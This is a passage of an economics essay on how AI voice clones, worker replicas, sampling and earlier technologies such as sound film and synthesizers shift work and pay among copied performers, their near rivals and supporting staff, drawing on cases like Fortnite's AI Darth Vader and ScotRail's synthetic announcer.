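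Far more people sell copies of their voices through ElevenLabs, whose cloning software featured in several of the listening tests. Customers pay to generate speech, and the voice's owner earns money each time. Sellers must first read a prompt aloud within a set time so the company can check that the voice is theirs, as ElevenLabs' *Einführung von Voice Actor Payouts* explains. The scheme started in February 2024, and ElevenLabs' *We crossed $1M in Voice Library Payouts* announced the first million dollars later that year. Total payments reached $11 million in November 2025 and more than $22 million six months later, when over 10,400 people were earning, according to ElevenLabs (2026).

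If those 10,400 people had shared the latest $11 million equally, each would have received about $175 a month, but the split was almost certainly unequal. Novyny.LIVE's *Some AI voice "donors" receive up to USD 10,000 per month* relayed the company's figures for its top earners when total payments had passed $5 million. One person earning $10,000 a month receives as much as 57 average sellers, so the typical seller probably gets well under $175.

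ElevenLabs has publicised some of its successful sellers. Jessica Anne Bogart, an actor in animated series, earned more from the marketplace than from her previous five years of acting. Some customers who found her through the clone also hired her for live sessions. Brad Barlow, a radio host in Idaho, has 20 voices on sale and uses other people's voices in his station's commercials. The company chose these examples, so they show what is possible but not what a new seller should expect.

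Sellers choose a price tier, the permitted uses and a notice period of up to two years for withdrawing their voice. The notice period protects customers who have built a series around a voice, but it also delays when a seller can threaten to leave.

The marketplace's voice search probably also holds prices down. Customers can upload a recording, and the software looks for similar voices. A producer who likes one narrator but not her price can find a similar voice in seconds, which gives the producer a better fallback in negotiations. The search must also bring some little-known sellers work they would never have found, so it may redistribute income as well as reduce it.

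ElevenLabs gains from its whole collection of voices, and few of the voice owners are hard to replace. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Jamie Foxx, Squid Game Creator Invest in AI Startup ElevenLabs* reported a valuation of $11 billion, about 500 times everything the company had paid to voice owners by then. A valuation reflects expected profits and other products, so the two sums aren't shares of the same total. Still, the gap is consistent with the theory that replaceable voice owners capture little of the value.

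Fees for celebrities are mostly secret. The singers Charlie Puth, Demi Lovato and John Legend have let YouTube users make soundtracks with AI versions of their voices, and digital copies of David Beckham and Peyton Manning have appeared in commercials. The boxer and internet personality Jake Paul let people put his likeness into videos made with OpenAI's Sora app in October 2025. According to Scientific American, he reported more than a billion views in six days and described himself as an OpenAI investor. Publicity and a rise in the value of his investment may therefore have been worth more to him than a fee.

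### The Khaby Lame deal

The largest reported price for copying one person is a poor measure of what such a copy is worth. Khaby Lame, a silent comedian with more than 160 million TikTok followers, agreed in January 2026 to sell the company that manages his brand to Rich Sparkle Holdings, a Hong Kong firm. Fortune (2026) reported a price of $975 million, all in Rich Sparkle's shares. The deal covered his endorsements and online sales as well as the right to build an AI double from his image, voice and behaviour.

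Rich Sparkle was to have exclusive use of the double for 36 months and predicted that it could help generate $4 billion in sales. According to TheWrap's *TikTok's Biggest Star Watched His $975 Million AI Deal Fizzle Out*, the firm was a printing business with no real record of working with online creators. Its shares reached $150 shortly after the announcement but had fallen to $8.52 by April 2026. According to a regulatory filing of 31 March, the deal had not closed and still depended on checks and stock exchange approval. No filing showed that Lame's company had received its shares, and he had removed Rich Sparkle's stock symbol from his social media profiles.

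Several brokers had restricted trading in the shares. Alicia Weaver, an executive at a media agency, likened the events to a pump-and-dump scheme, in which insiders talk up a cheap share and then sell it. She doubted that Lame had knowingly taken part. Rich Sparkle did not respond to TheWrap's request for comment.

Even without those doubts, the $975 million was to be paid in new Rich Sparkle shares, with 75 million going to Lame's side. The share price and total market value that TheWrap reported imply that the company already had about 15 million shares, so his side would have owned more than four fifths of the enlarged company. Most of what he was getting for his future earnings was therefore a claim on those same earnings. The media lawyer Edward Klaris advised creators who license a digital double to insist on guaranteed minimum royalties, which would have paid Lame something whatever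 happened to the shares.

### When the employer already holds the records

Lame had something that Rich Sparkle couldn't take without his agreement, but many employees have already given their employers the material for a copy, in stored emails and chats. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied an AI assistant that learned from such records. A large US software company gave the assistant to its customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. It suggested replies while they typed, and they could edit or ignore its suggestions.

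The developer trained the assistant on the company's past conversations. The data for each conversation included its length and whether the agent solved the problem, and the developer marked the agents the company considered top performers. From their conversations, the assistant could learn habits that are hard to write down as rules, such as asking the right question early or calming an angry customer.

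The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had few trainers and a limited budget. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare how work changed over the same months for agents who had just gained access and agents who hadn't. Their data covered 3 million chats and 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom used the assistant.

Access to the assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30 percent, and new agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months'. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell a little. Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones. During software outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than before they had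 it, so they had apparently learned from it.

The assistant blended many people's habits, and customers with a login problem didn't care which agent helped them, so this was not individual substitution. But the assistant could still weaken the best agents' bargaining position. Suppose a top agent solves 3 problems an hour and a novice solves 2, each problem is worth $10 to the company, and the top agent can bargain for half the difference. Her skill earns her an extra $5 an hour. If the assistant raises the novice to 2.6 and leaves her at 3, her extra pay falls to $2 an hour.

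Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't tell whether this happened because they had no data on individual pay. Managers told them that performance bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's earnings. The bonus an agent earns for her own conversations doesn't pay her for improving those of thousands of other people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether workers should be compensated for supplying training data.

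Top agents would find it hard to demand that payment. The company already had their old conversations, so a refusal would have come too late. Even if the company had needed permission, each top agent would have faced the many-donors problem, because the others could have supplied much the same lessons.

Workers have more bargaining power over problems nobody has solved yet. The best agents began following the assistant's suggestions more often, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if these agents contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions of the AI may handle new problems less well. A company that wants new solutions to copy may eventually have to pay for them, because an agent who quits still takes away whatever they would have worked out next.

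### Copies of particular colleagues

In 2026, firms also began to copy individual employees. On 30 March, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer in Shanghai, released a free program called colleague.skill, which turns a person's work messages and documents into instructions for an AI agent. The South China Morning Post reported that he built it in under four hours and meant it for when a colleague leaves behind a mass of neglected documents. Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) reports that nearly 15,000 users of the software site GitHub starred it within days. Zhou was uneasy when users began talking about "refining" their colleagues.

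Making the copy can be part of a worker's job. Xu Kejia, a Stanford student, took an internship at a Chinese technology company to write animation scripts but found that her real task was teaching an AI to write with a human feel. Caixin's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) reported that this was often slower than writing the scripts herself. The company paid her an ordinary wage for her time, so any charge for work the AI might later take from her would have had to be included in that wage.

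Other employers collect the material in the background. Caixin reported that Meta began capturing employees' clicks, keystrokes and screens in April 2026 to train AI agents, and that staff could not opt out. *When workers become 'skills'* describes how companies can turn emails and traces of ordinary work into assets they reuse elsewhere. Employees without a right to refuse can protect themselves only by looking for another job, and the employer keeps what it has recorded.

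Chinese law may give employees more to bargain with. Song Xiaoran, a lawyer in Beijing, told Caixin that training AI on employees' data goes beyond normal staff management and requires their explicit consent. Song also believes employees can restrict use of the data after they resign. A court in Hangzhou ruled against a company that had tried to cut a worker's pay by 40 percent because of AI, and awarded the worker 261,000 yuan, about $38,300. Although the award was for being replaced rather than copied, the prospect of such awards makes replacing staff more expensive, which weakens the employer's fallback in any pay negotiation.

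An employee who resigned from a gaming media company in Shandong province consented to the company keeping an AI copy of him. Work in China's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* reported that the copy answered routine questions, organised spreadsheets and sent calendar invitations. A source at the company admitted that it wasn't as smart as he was. Somebody who is leaving anyway has little reason to charge much for such a copy, because he no longer has a wage there to protect. Former colleagues who still do the same routine work could lose pay or hours to the copy, and the company doesn't need their consent to use it.

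## Voice acting: who loses work when a voice is copied

An actor who licenses her voice decides only for herself, like the employee in Shandong who let his company keep a copy of him, but other people may lose more work than she does.

A copied voice can affect four groups. The first is the person copied, and the second is her near rivals, such as sound-alikes. The third is other voice actors, who do jobs that any competent speaker could do, such as telephone menus and training videos. The fourth is the directors, sound engineers, editors and scriptwriters who work alongside the actor, many of whom are paid only if somebody comes into a studio.

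### How the losses differ

Suppose game studios have 100 voice jobs in a month. They want a certain star for 10 of them, and any competent voice will do for the other 90. The star has time for 4 of the 10, and sound-alikes get the other 6. The table uses these invented figures to compare what happens if she licenses a replica, which takes over those 6 jobs and one of her own, with what happens if a generic synthetic voice takes half of the other 90.

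| Situation | Star | Sound-alikes | Other voice actors | Jobs done by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 4 | 6 | 90 | 100 |
| Licensed replica of the star | 3, plus 7 licence fees | 0 | 90 | 93 |
| Generic synthetic voice | 4 | 6 | 45 | 55 |

The replica puts the sound-alikes out of work but barely reduces the total number of jobs. The generic voice removes almost half the jobs, but the sound-alikes keep theirs because that voice doesn't sound like the star. A researcher could therefore probably infer the kind of substitution from which jobs disappeared.

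In a real market the losses would spread, because sound-alikes with no work would compete for the ordinary jobs and push down the pay. A bank that could never afford the star might use her replica for its telephone menu if the licence were cheap enough. The generic voice would also give studios a better fallback when they negotiate with the star, so she could keep all 4 jobs and still earn less from them.

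For engineers and directors, the method of copying probably matters more than whose voice it is. Text-to-speech software needs only a script, so once somebody has built the voice, there is no session to direct or record. With voice conversion, somebody still has to perform the lines, and a director may still want to attend the session. A studio could use either method to produce the star's voice or an invented one.

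### Darth Vader in Fortnite

James Earl Jones voiced Darth Vader in the *Star Wars* films. In 2022 he signed an agreement that let Lucasfilm, the studio behind the series, replicate his voice for future uses of the character, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Replica*. He died in September 2024.

On 16 May 2025 Epic Games added a talking Vader to Fortnite, its online combat game. The first player to find him could recruit him, and then everyone on that player's team could take turns talking to him, as Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025) explained. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, and an ElevenLabs model turned them into speech, according to WDWNT's *Epic Games Adds Darth Vader Conversational AI Feature to Fortnite* (2025). The Walt Disney Company, which owns Lucasfilm, said it had consulted Jones's family closely.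 The family said Jones had always wanted fans of all ages to go on experiencing the character.

Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reported the same day that players had Vader swearing in Jones's voice and that Epic had rushed out a fix. Epic had already written instructions and filters to keep the character within its rules. It also set him to leave the team of any player who kept trying to make him break them. A dead actor has no future sessions to lose, so the main risk when his family licenses his voice is damage to his reputation, which in this case began within hours.

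Three days after the launch, SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees dealings between private employers and unions. SAG-AFTRA's *Charge Against Employer* (2025) names Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's contract. The union accuses Llama of changing terms of employment without notice or bargaining, "by utilizing AI-generated voices to replace bargaining unit work". Bargaining unit work means the jobs of the employees the union represents.

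SAG-AFTRA objected on behalf of members who had lost work, including those who used to match Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone" in video games. These actors are near rivals of Jones in the strictest sense, since producers hired them to sound like him. The union did not object on Jones's behalf, and its public statement welcomed the right of members and their estates to control their replicas.

At the launch, Game File had suggested that Jones's voice no longer involved the union because he was dead. According to TheWrap, the union held that a company with a dead actor's consent still has to bargain, because the replica takes work that could go to a living member. Publicity law gave Jones the right to license his voice, while the union claimed a separate right to a say over the job of playing Vader in a game, whoever's voice the character had. Proskauer (2025), a law firm, likewise saw the dispute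 as mainly about the process rather than the technology, and noted that management rights clauses in a union contract can permit or restrict the introduction of AI.

The charge probably ended without a ruling on whether an employer must bargain before it replaces sound-alikes with a licensed replica. Bloomberg Law explained that the Board's regional offices investigate such charges before the agency issues any complaint of its own. According to Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025), several accounts on X, including a well-known Fortnite leaker, posted on 31 July that the union had dropped the case. Neither the union nor Epic had confirmed it. The timing is plausible because union members had approved a new video-game contract about three weeks earlier.

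The amount of work the sound-alikes lost is also unclear. The charge lists 26 workers at Llama but does not give the number who had ever played Vader. Much of what the replica did was work that no actor could have done. In one clip that Game File described, Vader asked a player standing near a Jeep whether it had proved less inspiring than expected. A sound-alike could have recorded a few hundred lines in advance but could not have answered every player. The sound-alikes therefore lost only the fixed lines Epic would otherwise have paid them to record, which are far fewer than the lines the replica spoke.

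The people who work alongside an actor would have lost those sessions too. Recorded lines need a writer, a director and an engineer, but Gemini generated Vader's lines while the game was running. Some of the work moved to the Epic staff who wrote the character's instructions and filters. The generated lines also added a running cost, since developers usually pay for each reply an AI character gives. Epic wouldn't discuss how it arranged those payments.

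Within a year, Epic was offering similar technology for characters with no famous voice behind them. An April 2026 update to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite* describes Conversations, a feature that lets people who build their own Fortnite levels add talking AI characters. Many of these people are hobbyists who would never have hired an actor, but for those who would have, this is occupational substitution, which threatens many more actors than the few who can voice Vader.

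### A dubbing voice and its successor

Alain Dorval was Sylvester Stallone's French voice for nearly fifty years and died in February 2024. In January 2025, ElevenLabs announced that it would recreate Dorval's voice for the French version of *Armor*, a Stallone thriller. Dorval's daughter, the French government minister Aurore Bergé, said the family had agreed only to a test and had kept the right to approve any use.

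As with Vader, the person copied was dead, so only living actors could lose work. The dubbing job is worth more to a successor than one game is to a sound-alike, because French distributors tend to keep the same voice for a foreign star. An actor who takes over from Dorval can expect to be hired for Stallone's later films too, and could lose all of those jobs to a replica good enough for one film.

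Dubbing actors could also lose work to the stars they dub. Software can translate Stallone's lines and speak them in French in a copy of his voice. Stallone may be paid for this, and he would compete closely with the actors who dub him in each country. Owning the rights to his own voice would do little to help an actor like Dorval, because the distributor would no longer want that voice.

### Audiobook narrators

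Living narrators can lose recording sessions to their own replicas. Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, runs a marketplace called ACX where authors and publishers hire narrators. In September 2024, Audible invited a small group of American narrators to make AI replicas of their voices. Audible said that narrators would choose which books their replicas read, could correct pronunciation and pacing, and would receive a share of the royalties on each title.

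These terms let a narrator refuse any book and earn more if a book sells well. How much she gains still depends on how many of the replica's books she would otherwise have narrated herself.

Other narrators signed nothing, but they may lose more, because a popular narrator's replica could be used for the books she turns down. The narrator also corrects the replica's pronunciation herself, work that an editor or proof-listener might have done on a studio recording.

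At almost the same time, in late 2023, Amazon introduced a generic alternative called Virtual Voice, which lets self-publishing authors turn an e-book into an audiobook with a synthetic narrator. Many of these books would never have had an audio edition, because their sales could not cover a narrator's fee, so counting the books with synthetic narration would greatly overstate the number of jobs lost.

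Amazon runs both schemes, so it should be able to see whether an author who uses a replica or a Virtual Voice had hired narrators before, which few outsiders could find out.

### The announcer who won

Gayanne Potter's dispute with ScotRail is unusual because the person copied got her way. ReadSpeaker had appeared to promise her agents that it would never sell her recordings to anyone else, according to correspondence that Sky News saw and Classic FM described. But she said she could do little about it, because her contract predated modern voice cloning and the company was in Sweden, as Russell reported. Her complaint reached Scotland's first minister in June 2025. Transport Scotland, the government's transport agency, then said that ScotRail intended to use another voice "as soon as practicable", according to BBC News' *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains*.

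Her success did not create a job for another voice artist, because the replacement was also synthetic, came from the same supplier and used an employee's voice. Rail Technology Magazine quoted ScotRail's operations director as calling the new system "ethically produced", which is a fair description of how the railway treated the new donor. But the new system took as much work away from voice artists in general as the disputed one had.

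Iona replaced another announcer, not Potter. The title of TechRadar's *I've heard the same train announcement voice for 30 years* (2025) suggests that passengers had been listening to that announcer's recordings for decades. The announcer had recorded most of the messages long before, so the direct loss was only the occasional new session. If Potter lost work, it was with other clients, who could still buy Iona instead of hiring her.

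Some studio work remained. Vannessa Sloan's 18 sessions covered hundreds of words, sentences and station names, which engineers presumably had to record and edit. Staff had also learned to spell awkward names phonetically for the older voice, entering Milngavie as "Mill-guy". Building a synthetic announcer can therefore create temporary work for engineers and other staff, with very little left once the voice is finished.

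| Case | Person copied | Who else could lose work |
|---|---|---|
| Darth Vader in Fortnite | Dead, had agreed | Actors who matched his voice in games |
| Stallone's French voice | Dead, family said it had agreed only to a test | The actor who would have taken over the role |
| Audible's narrator replicas | Living, agrees to each book | Narrators whom authors hire when she is busy |
| ScotRail's Iona | Living, disputed the use | Any voice artist who could read announcements |

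In the first three cases, consent from the person copied or their family would not help the people in the last column. In the ScotRail case, even withdrawing the copy didn't help them.

### Pay and employment in creative work

These cases show who is at risk, but not how much work voice actors have lost overall. The broadest evidence on artists' earnings comes from the economist Christos Makridis, whose 2026 article for the Association for Cultural Economics International summarised a study of what happened to artistic occupations after modern generative AI spread in late 2022.

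Makridis ranked occupations by the share of their tasks that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could plausibly do or help with. He then compared changes in earnings, employment and hours between more and less exposed occupations. The comparison is fair only if these outcomes would have changed similarly in both groups without AI. He used payroll records from employers, household surveys that also cover the self-employed, and a survey that followed the same workers over time and asked how they used AI.

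Most of the estimated effects on pay were close to zero, and some were slightly positive. In some estimates, employment grew more slowly in the exposed occupations, but these results changed with the method. The effect on hours was clearer than the effect on pay. Artists who used AI mostly used it for early work such as finding ideas and drafting, so one possible explanation is that they were producing more versions of each piece for the same money.

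Makridis does not treat this as proof that artists are safe. Employers can stop hiring or offer fewer contracts well before they change pay rates, so losses might appear in employment first.

Makridis's study is a weak test for voice actors because it measures exposure to language models, which can write a script but need speech software to read it aloud. An actor's work might rank as safe even while she was losing jobs to a voice generator. The results are therefore more informative about writers than about narrators.

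Averages would also hide most of the harm from replicas. In the invented market of 100 jobs, the sound-alikes lost all their work when the star licensed her voice, but the number of jobs for people fell by only 7 percent. If those voice jobs made up a twentieth of all acting work, acting employment would fall by 0.35 percent, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. Even the generic voice, which removed 45 percent of the voice jobs, would reduce acting employment by only about 2 percent.

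Average pay can also hide a loss. If one narrator earns an extra $90,000 from her replica and nine others each lose $10,000, the average for all ten does not change. Koenig found the clearest effects of television in the numbers of entertainers earning very high or middling pay, and a study of replicas would need to look at the same numbers.

Studies of freelance websites have found clearer losses, though not in voice work. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed freelancers on Upwork. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, those in the most exposed occupations, such as writing and editing, got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month than other freelancers, and their monthly earnings fell by about 5 percent. A strong record on the site did not protect them. But good ratings show that a freelancer is competent,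 not that clients want that freelancer's own style, so this finding is weak evidence about signature output.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, analyzes nearly 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21 percent relative to posts for work they considered hard to automate, which included audio services. If clients were already replacing narrators with synthetic voices, the comparison would not have shown it, and the narrators' losses would have made the fall in writing and coding look smaller.

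### What voice actors expect

Surveys and statements from performers' organisations about voice work mostly record expectations. Equity, the British performers' union, surveyed its members for *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2022). Of those surveyed, 65 percent thought AI threatened jobs in the performing arts, rising to 93 percent among audio artists. The Australian Association of Voice Actors told a parliamentary inquiry in 2024 that about 5,000 local voice actors' jobs were at risk.

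The most precise forecast in this area is for the translators and writers who work alongside the actors, adapting scripts for dubbing and subtitles. A 2024 study commissioned by CISAC, an international federation of authors' societies, predicted that they would be the creators most exposed to AI, with 56 percent of their income at risk by 2028.

Voice actors may be right to worry, since they notice early when a regular client stops calling. But they often can't tell whether the client chose a cheaper human, cancelled the project or switched to a synthetic voice. People who have lost work may also be more likely to answer a survey about AI. The survey numbers are therefore poor evidence of how many jobs AI has taken, though they are good evidence of how widely voice actors fear it.

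None of these studies or surveys separates the effect of copying a particular person's voice from the effect of generic synthetic speech. ElevenLabs' payments to voice owners come closest, because each payment is for the use of one person's clone. But they show only what the owner gained, not any sessions the owner lost or the effects on other actors.

### What a better study would record

A study would need data on individual jobs to separate the two effects, because the difference lies in what the buyer wanted. For each job, it would record whether the buyer asked for a named person, someone who sounded like that person, or just a type of voice, such as a warm, female Scottish voice. It would also record who or what did the job and, if a replica did it, whose voice was copied and whether that person was paid.

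Researchers would also have to ask what the buyer would have done without the synthetic voice. A self-publishing author might have hired nobody. Epic might have recorded a few hundred lines with a sound-alike. Buyers' answers are not fully reliable, but researchers could use past bookings to help check them. An author who hired a narrator for four books and used a synthetic voice for the fifth has probably replaced a narrator.

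Researchers could measure how a performer's replica affects her near rivals by comparing their bookings before and after it goes on sale. Software can already score how similar two voices are, so researchers could divide other narrators into those who sound like her and those who don't. Suppose bookings fall by 20 percent in the following year for the similar voices and by 12 percent for the rest. Generic synthetic speech and any general slump should affect both groups about equally, so the replica would account for roughly the 8-point difference.

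That estimate could be too low. If the similar-sounding narrators seek other work, they take bookings from the rest, so part of the replica's effect appears in both groups. Narrators who work in another language would be a better comparison if the replica's licence covered only English.

The performer's gain or loss is harder to measure, because people choose when to license their voices. A narrator whose bookings are already falling has more reason to sell a replica, so researchers could wrongly blame the replica for the decline. Audible or another marketplace could avoid this problem by offering replicas to more narrators than it could take at first and assigning the early places by lottery. Comparing the winners' live bookings with those of the narrators who had to wait would show whether a replica replaces its owner's sessions or brings in new clients. If the marketplace also recorded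 studio hours, the same comparison would show whether directors and engineers lost work even where the narrator gained.

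## Session musicians: from recorded sound to sampled players and AI music

Musicians had been losing work to recordings of other musicians for about a century before convincing voice clones appeared a few years ago. Sound film and synthesizers replaced whole groups of players, while sampling copied the playing of individuals, such as the drummers Clyde Stubblefield and Gregory Coleman.

A *session musician* plays on other people's recordings. A producer hires the player for one session at a time, usually for a flat fee, and often leaves the player's name off the record. In the United States and Canada, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the main musicians' union, negotiates minimum fees with the record companies. The AFM's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Signatory Packet* (2026) sets the minimum for a "side musician" at $488.29 for three hours, during which the producer may record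 up to 15 minutes of music. A "royalty artist", by contrast, has a record deal that pays at least 3 percent of a record's suggested retail price, according to the AFM's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Musician Packet* (2025). A drummer in demand can ask for more than the minimum, but the minimum itself doesn't depend on how much the drumming contributes to the record.

### Theatre orchestras and sound film

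Cinemas in the silent era hired pianists, organists and sometimes whole orchestras to accompany films. Izod suggests in *Screen Tests* that in Britain these jobs employed players who would otherwise have lost work as music-hall audiences shrank. Sound film ended those jobs because a studio could record an orchestra once and every cinema could play the recording. Few people in the audience knew who the musicians were, so this was occupational substitution.

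Cinemas quickly dismissed their musicians. In November 1928, Variety listed 19 cinemas of the Loew chain in and around New York that had dropped their musicians and organists, even though union leaders had met Loew's executives. A year later, Time's *Weber v. Robots* reported that the AFM's president, Joseph Weber, put the number of jobless musicians at 10,000. Weber had a reason to choose a high figure, since the union was running advertisements in some 600 newspapers that showed a robot plucking a harp. The records of the British union's Glasgow branch listed 70 unemployed musicians in September 1929, soon after sound film reached Britain.

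The advertisements didn't work. *Musicians vs. the Talkies*, a history by Local 802 AFM, the union's New York branch, concedes that audiences had embraced sound film by 1936. It adds that a sound film was the same at every showing, unlike a silent film accompanied by an orchestra. Radio replaced few of the lost jobs. According to Wald's *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry*, which draws on James Kraft's history of the period, Weber complained in 1937 that barely a tenth of the 600 commercial stations employed musicians, and that they provided fewer than 800 full-time jobs.

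Well-known bandleaders had a different complaint, because they were competing with their own records. Fred Waring charged $13,500 a week for his orchestra, but a radio station could buy one of his records for 75 cents and play it on the air. In 1937 Pennsylvania's highest court upheld an order that stopped a Philadelphia station from broadcasting his records. A federal appeals court later ruled against another bandleader, Paul Whiteman, in a similar case. If the courts had given bandleaders a lasting right to control broadcasts of their records, Waring could have charged stations for it, but a violinist dismissed by a cinema would have gained nothing.

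### The 1942 recording ban and its fund

Musicians lost jobs to records made by other musicians, many of them in the same union. A player who refused to record would lose the fee, and somebody else would make the record. The 1,000 narrators in the earlier example had the same problem.

The union's Chicago branch tried to solve the problem alone in 1937, when its leader, James Petrillo, forbade members to make records without permission. Several recording companies left the city. The restriction lasted a year and cost local musicians an estimated $150,000 in wages, Wald notes. Petrillo became president of the whole union in 1940 and barred all members from recording from 1 August 1942. He claimed records were ruining the jobs of 60 percent of the membership, according to Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening*.

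A national ban left the companies with fewer alternatives than a local one, and the war kept them from moving the work to Europe. By April 1943 new releases had almost stopped, although a wartime shortage of shellac, used to make records, also limited production. The companies' best remaining option was to record singers, whom the ban did not cover. Petrillo asked leading singers not to help them, but in June Frank Sinatra began a series of records backed only by a vocal group.

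Decca, which made about a quarter of American records, settled in September 1943. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944, a month after the violinist Jascha Heifetz left RCA Victor for Decca so that he could record again. His departure probably wasn't decisive, but a company that could lose its stars to a rival had more reason to settle with the other players too.

Decca agreed to pay from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record (about 0.7 percent) to 2.5 percent on records that cost more than $2. The union put this money into a fund that hired members at standard rates to give free public concerts, and none of it went to the musicians on the record. The fund created jobs for musicians whom records had displaced, whereas a royalty for the recording musicians would have rewarded people who already had work. Petrillo also had a legal reason to avoid direct royalties, which might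 have broken wartime limits on wages.

The fund depended on the union's power to stop nearly everyone from recording, and Congress soon restricted that power. A 1947 law prohibited unions from forcing employers to pay for services nobody performed, and another clause threatened the fund. Refusing to record was still legal, so when the union banned recording again in 1948, it said its members were giving up the work for good. The dispute ended with an independent trust fund that paid for live music.

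These records do not show how many jobs the concerts created. Union membership rose from 147,000 to 232,000 between 1944 and 1948, which suggests that musicians approved of Petrillo, but membership figures include people with little or no work.

### Synthesizers and drum machines

Recording a part still required someone to play it once. A synthesizer lets one keyboard player imitate an orchestra, and a drum machine plays a pattern a producer has programmed.

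When the singer Barry Manilow toured Britain in January 1982, he used synthesizer players in place of the orchestra he had brought on his previous tour. Duxson (2022) recounts in *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today* that the Central London branch of the Musicians' Union passed a motion on 23 May to ban the machines. The motion covered any electronic device "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments", according to MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths*. Its supporters feared that technicians would fill the orchestra pits of London's West End theatres.

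Accounts differ on whether the motion became union policy. Duxson writes that the union eventually lifted its ban. MusicRadar cites a union history site according to which the motion never became policy, though an executive committee passed a resolution about synthesizers later that year. Either way, the union didn't keep synthesizers out of British music.

There is much less evidence on the number of jobs lost than there is for sound film, because cinemas dismissed their orchestras publicly and all at once, whereas a producer who programs a drum machine just doesn't hire a drummer. Some of the work also moved to other musicians, as when Manilow replaced his string players with synthesizer players for a tour.

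The AFM responded by counting the people who operated the machines as musicians. Its recording contract covers anyone who makes a computer, sequencer or synthesizer produce music. If one musician records several parts in turn, the employer must pay as much as it would for separate players. But a keyboard player can produce the sound of a whole string section in one pass, which seems to count as one part. At the current minimum, 20 string players would cost about $9,800 for a session, while the keyboard player would cost $488, or twice that if nobody else was playing.

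Manilow needed something that sounded enough like an orchestra, and the audience had come to hear him, so it did not matter whose playing the synthesizer resembled.

### Sampling a particular drummer

Sampling, in which a producer builds part of an existing recording into a new one, copied the playing of individual musicians. Clyde Stubblefield drummed for the funk singer James Brown from 1965 to 1971. A 20-second passage of his playing on Brown's "Funky Drummer" appears in more than 1,300 songs by acts from Public Enemy to Ed Sheeran, according to The Conversation's *The story of the funky drummer*.

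Stubblefield received a session fee. He later said that he had invented all his patterns and that Brown "never told me how to play or what to play", according to Not So Modern Drummer's *Clyde Stubblefield dead at 73, famous as drummer for James Brown*. But a recorded song has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, and a producer needs a licence for both to sample it legally. Stubblefield had no share in either. Brown typically hired musicians on a "work-for-hire" basis and credited himself as the sole author, according to The Conversation's *Funky Drummer*. Early rappers almost never paid for the sample, and any royalties they paid went to Brown as the songwriter, China Daily (2011) reported.

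A share in the recording would have only partly protected Stubblefield. Section 114(b) permits imitation, so a producer who couldn't afford the sample could hire another drummer to play the same beat.

Gregory Coleman played a short drum solo on "Amen, Brother" by the soul group the Winstons. Producers have sampled it in at least 6,174 songs, according to a WhoSampled count cited in the Recording Academy's *10 Most Controversial Hip Hop Samples*. Coleman received no royalties and was homeless when he died in 2006. The group's leader, Richard Spencer, said Coleman had no idea how widely producers had used his playing.

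Spencer had a stronger claim than Coleman, but it did him little good for decades. The money he finally received came from donations, according to The Week's *Man who wrote 'the most famous drum sample of all time'*. A legal right brings in little money when the infringers are numerous, mostly poor and hard to find.

Under the current AFM contract, a record company that licenses a recording for sampling generally pays $400 for the first sample and $250 for each further one, with different terms if the new song earns more than $25,000. At $250 each, 6,174 uses would come to about $1.5 million. But the money goes to a union fund, and the company owes it only when it grants a licence, which most of the people who sampled Coleman probably never requested.

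Sampling doesn't seem to have taken much work from Stubblefield or Coleman. Few of the producers who used their beats would otherwise have hired either man. They might have hired another drummer, used a drum machine, or made a different kind of record. In the dance music called jungle, producers used the sampler as an instrument, cutting Coleman's solo into pieces and rearranging it until it was barely recognisable. Any lost bookings were spread across drummers in general, even though each sample copied one person. Stubblefield and Coleman mainly lost a share of the money their playing brought in.

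### Why a distinctive player gets the standard fee

The bargaining formula used earlier for a cartoon actor helps explain these low fees. Suppose a record will bring in 1,000 before the producer pays a drummer, and several drummers would each play on it for 100. If one turns it down, the producer hires the next and keeps 900. The joint gain from hiring any particular drummer is therefore 1,000 − 900 − 100 = 0, and the fee is 100.

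Now suppose each drummer has a 1 in 100 chance of playing a beat that later earns 50,000 from samples. This adds an expected 500 to the value of hiring any of them, so no drummer is worth more than the next and the fee stays at 100. When a beat does succeed, the producer already owns the recording, so the drummer has nothing left to withhold.

A legal right to refuse sampling might not change much, because producers would ask drummers to sign it away at the booking. The right would be worth only an expected 250 to a drummer then, and anyone who refused would lose the job to a drummer who signed. A drummer who still held the right when the beat succeeded could expect half of the 50,000. The right would raise drummers' pay only if they couldn't sign it away, or if a union stopped producers from asking.

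Even then, 99 drummers in 100 would get nothing extra and one would get 25,000. A fund that collected the same money could pay each of the 100 drummers 250. Equal payments are an advantage when nobody knows in advance which recordings will matter, but they would leave the drummer in Coleman's position with 1 percent of what he would have earned without the fund.

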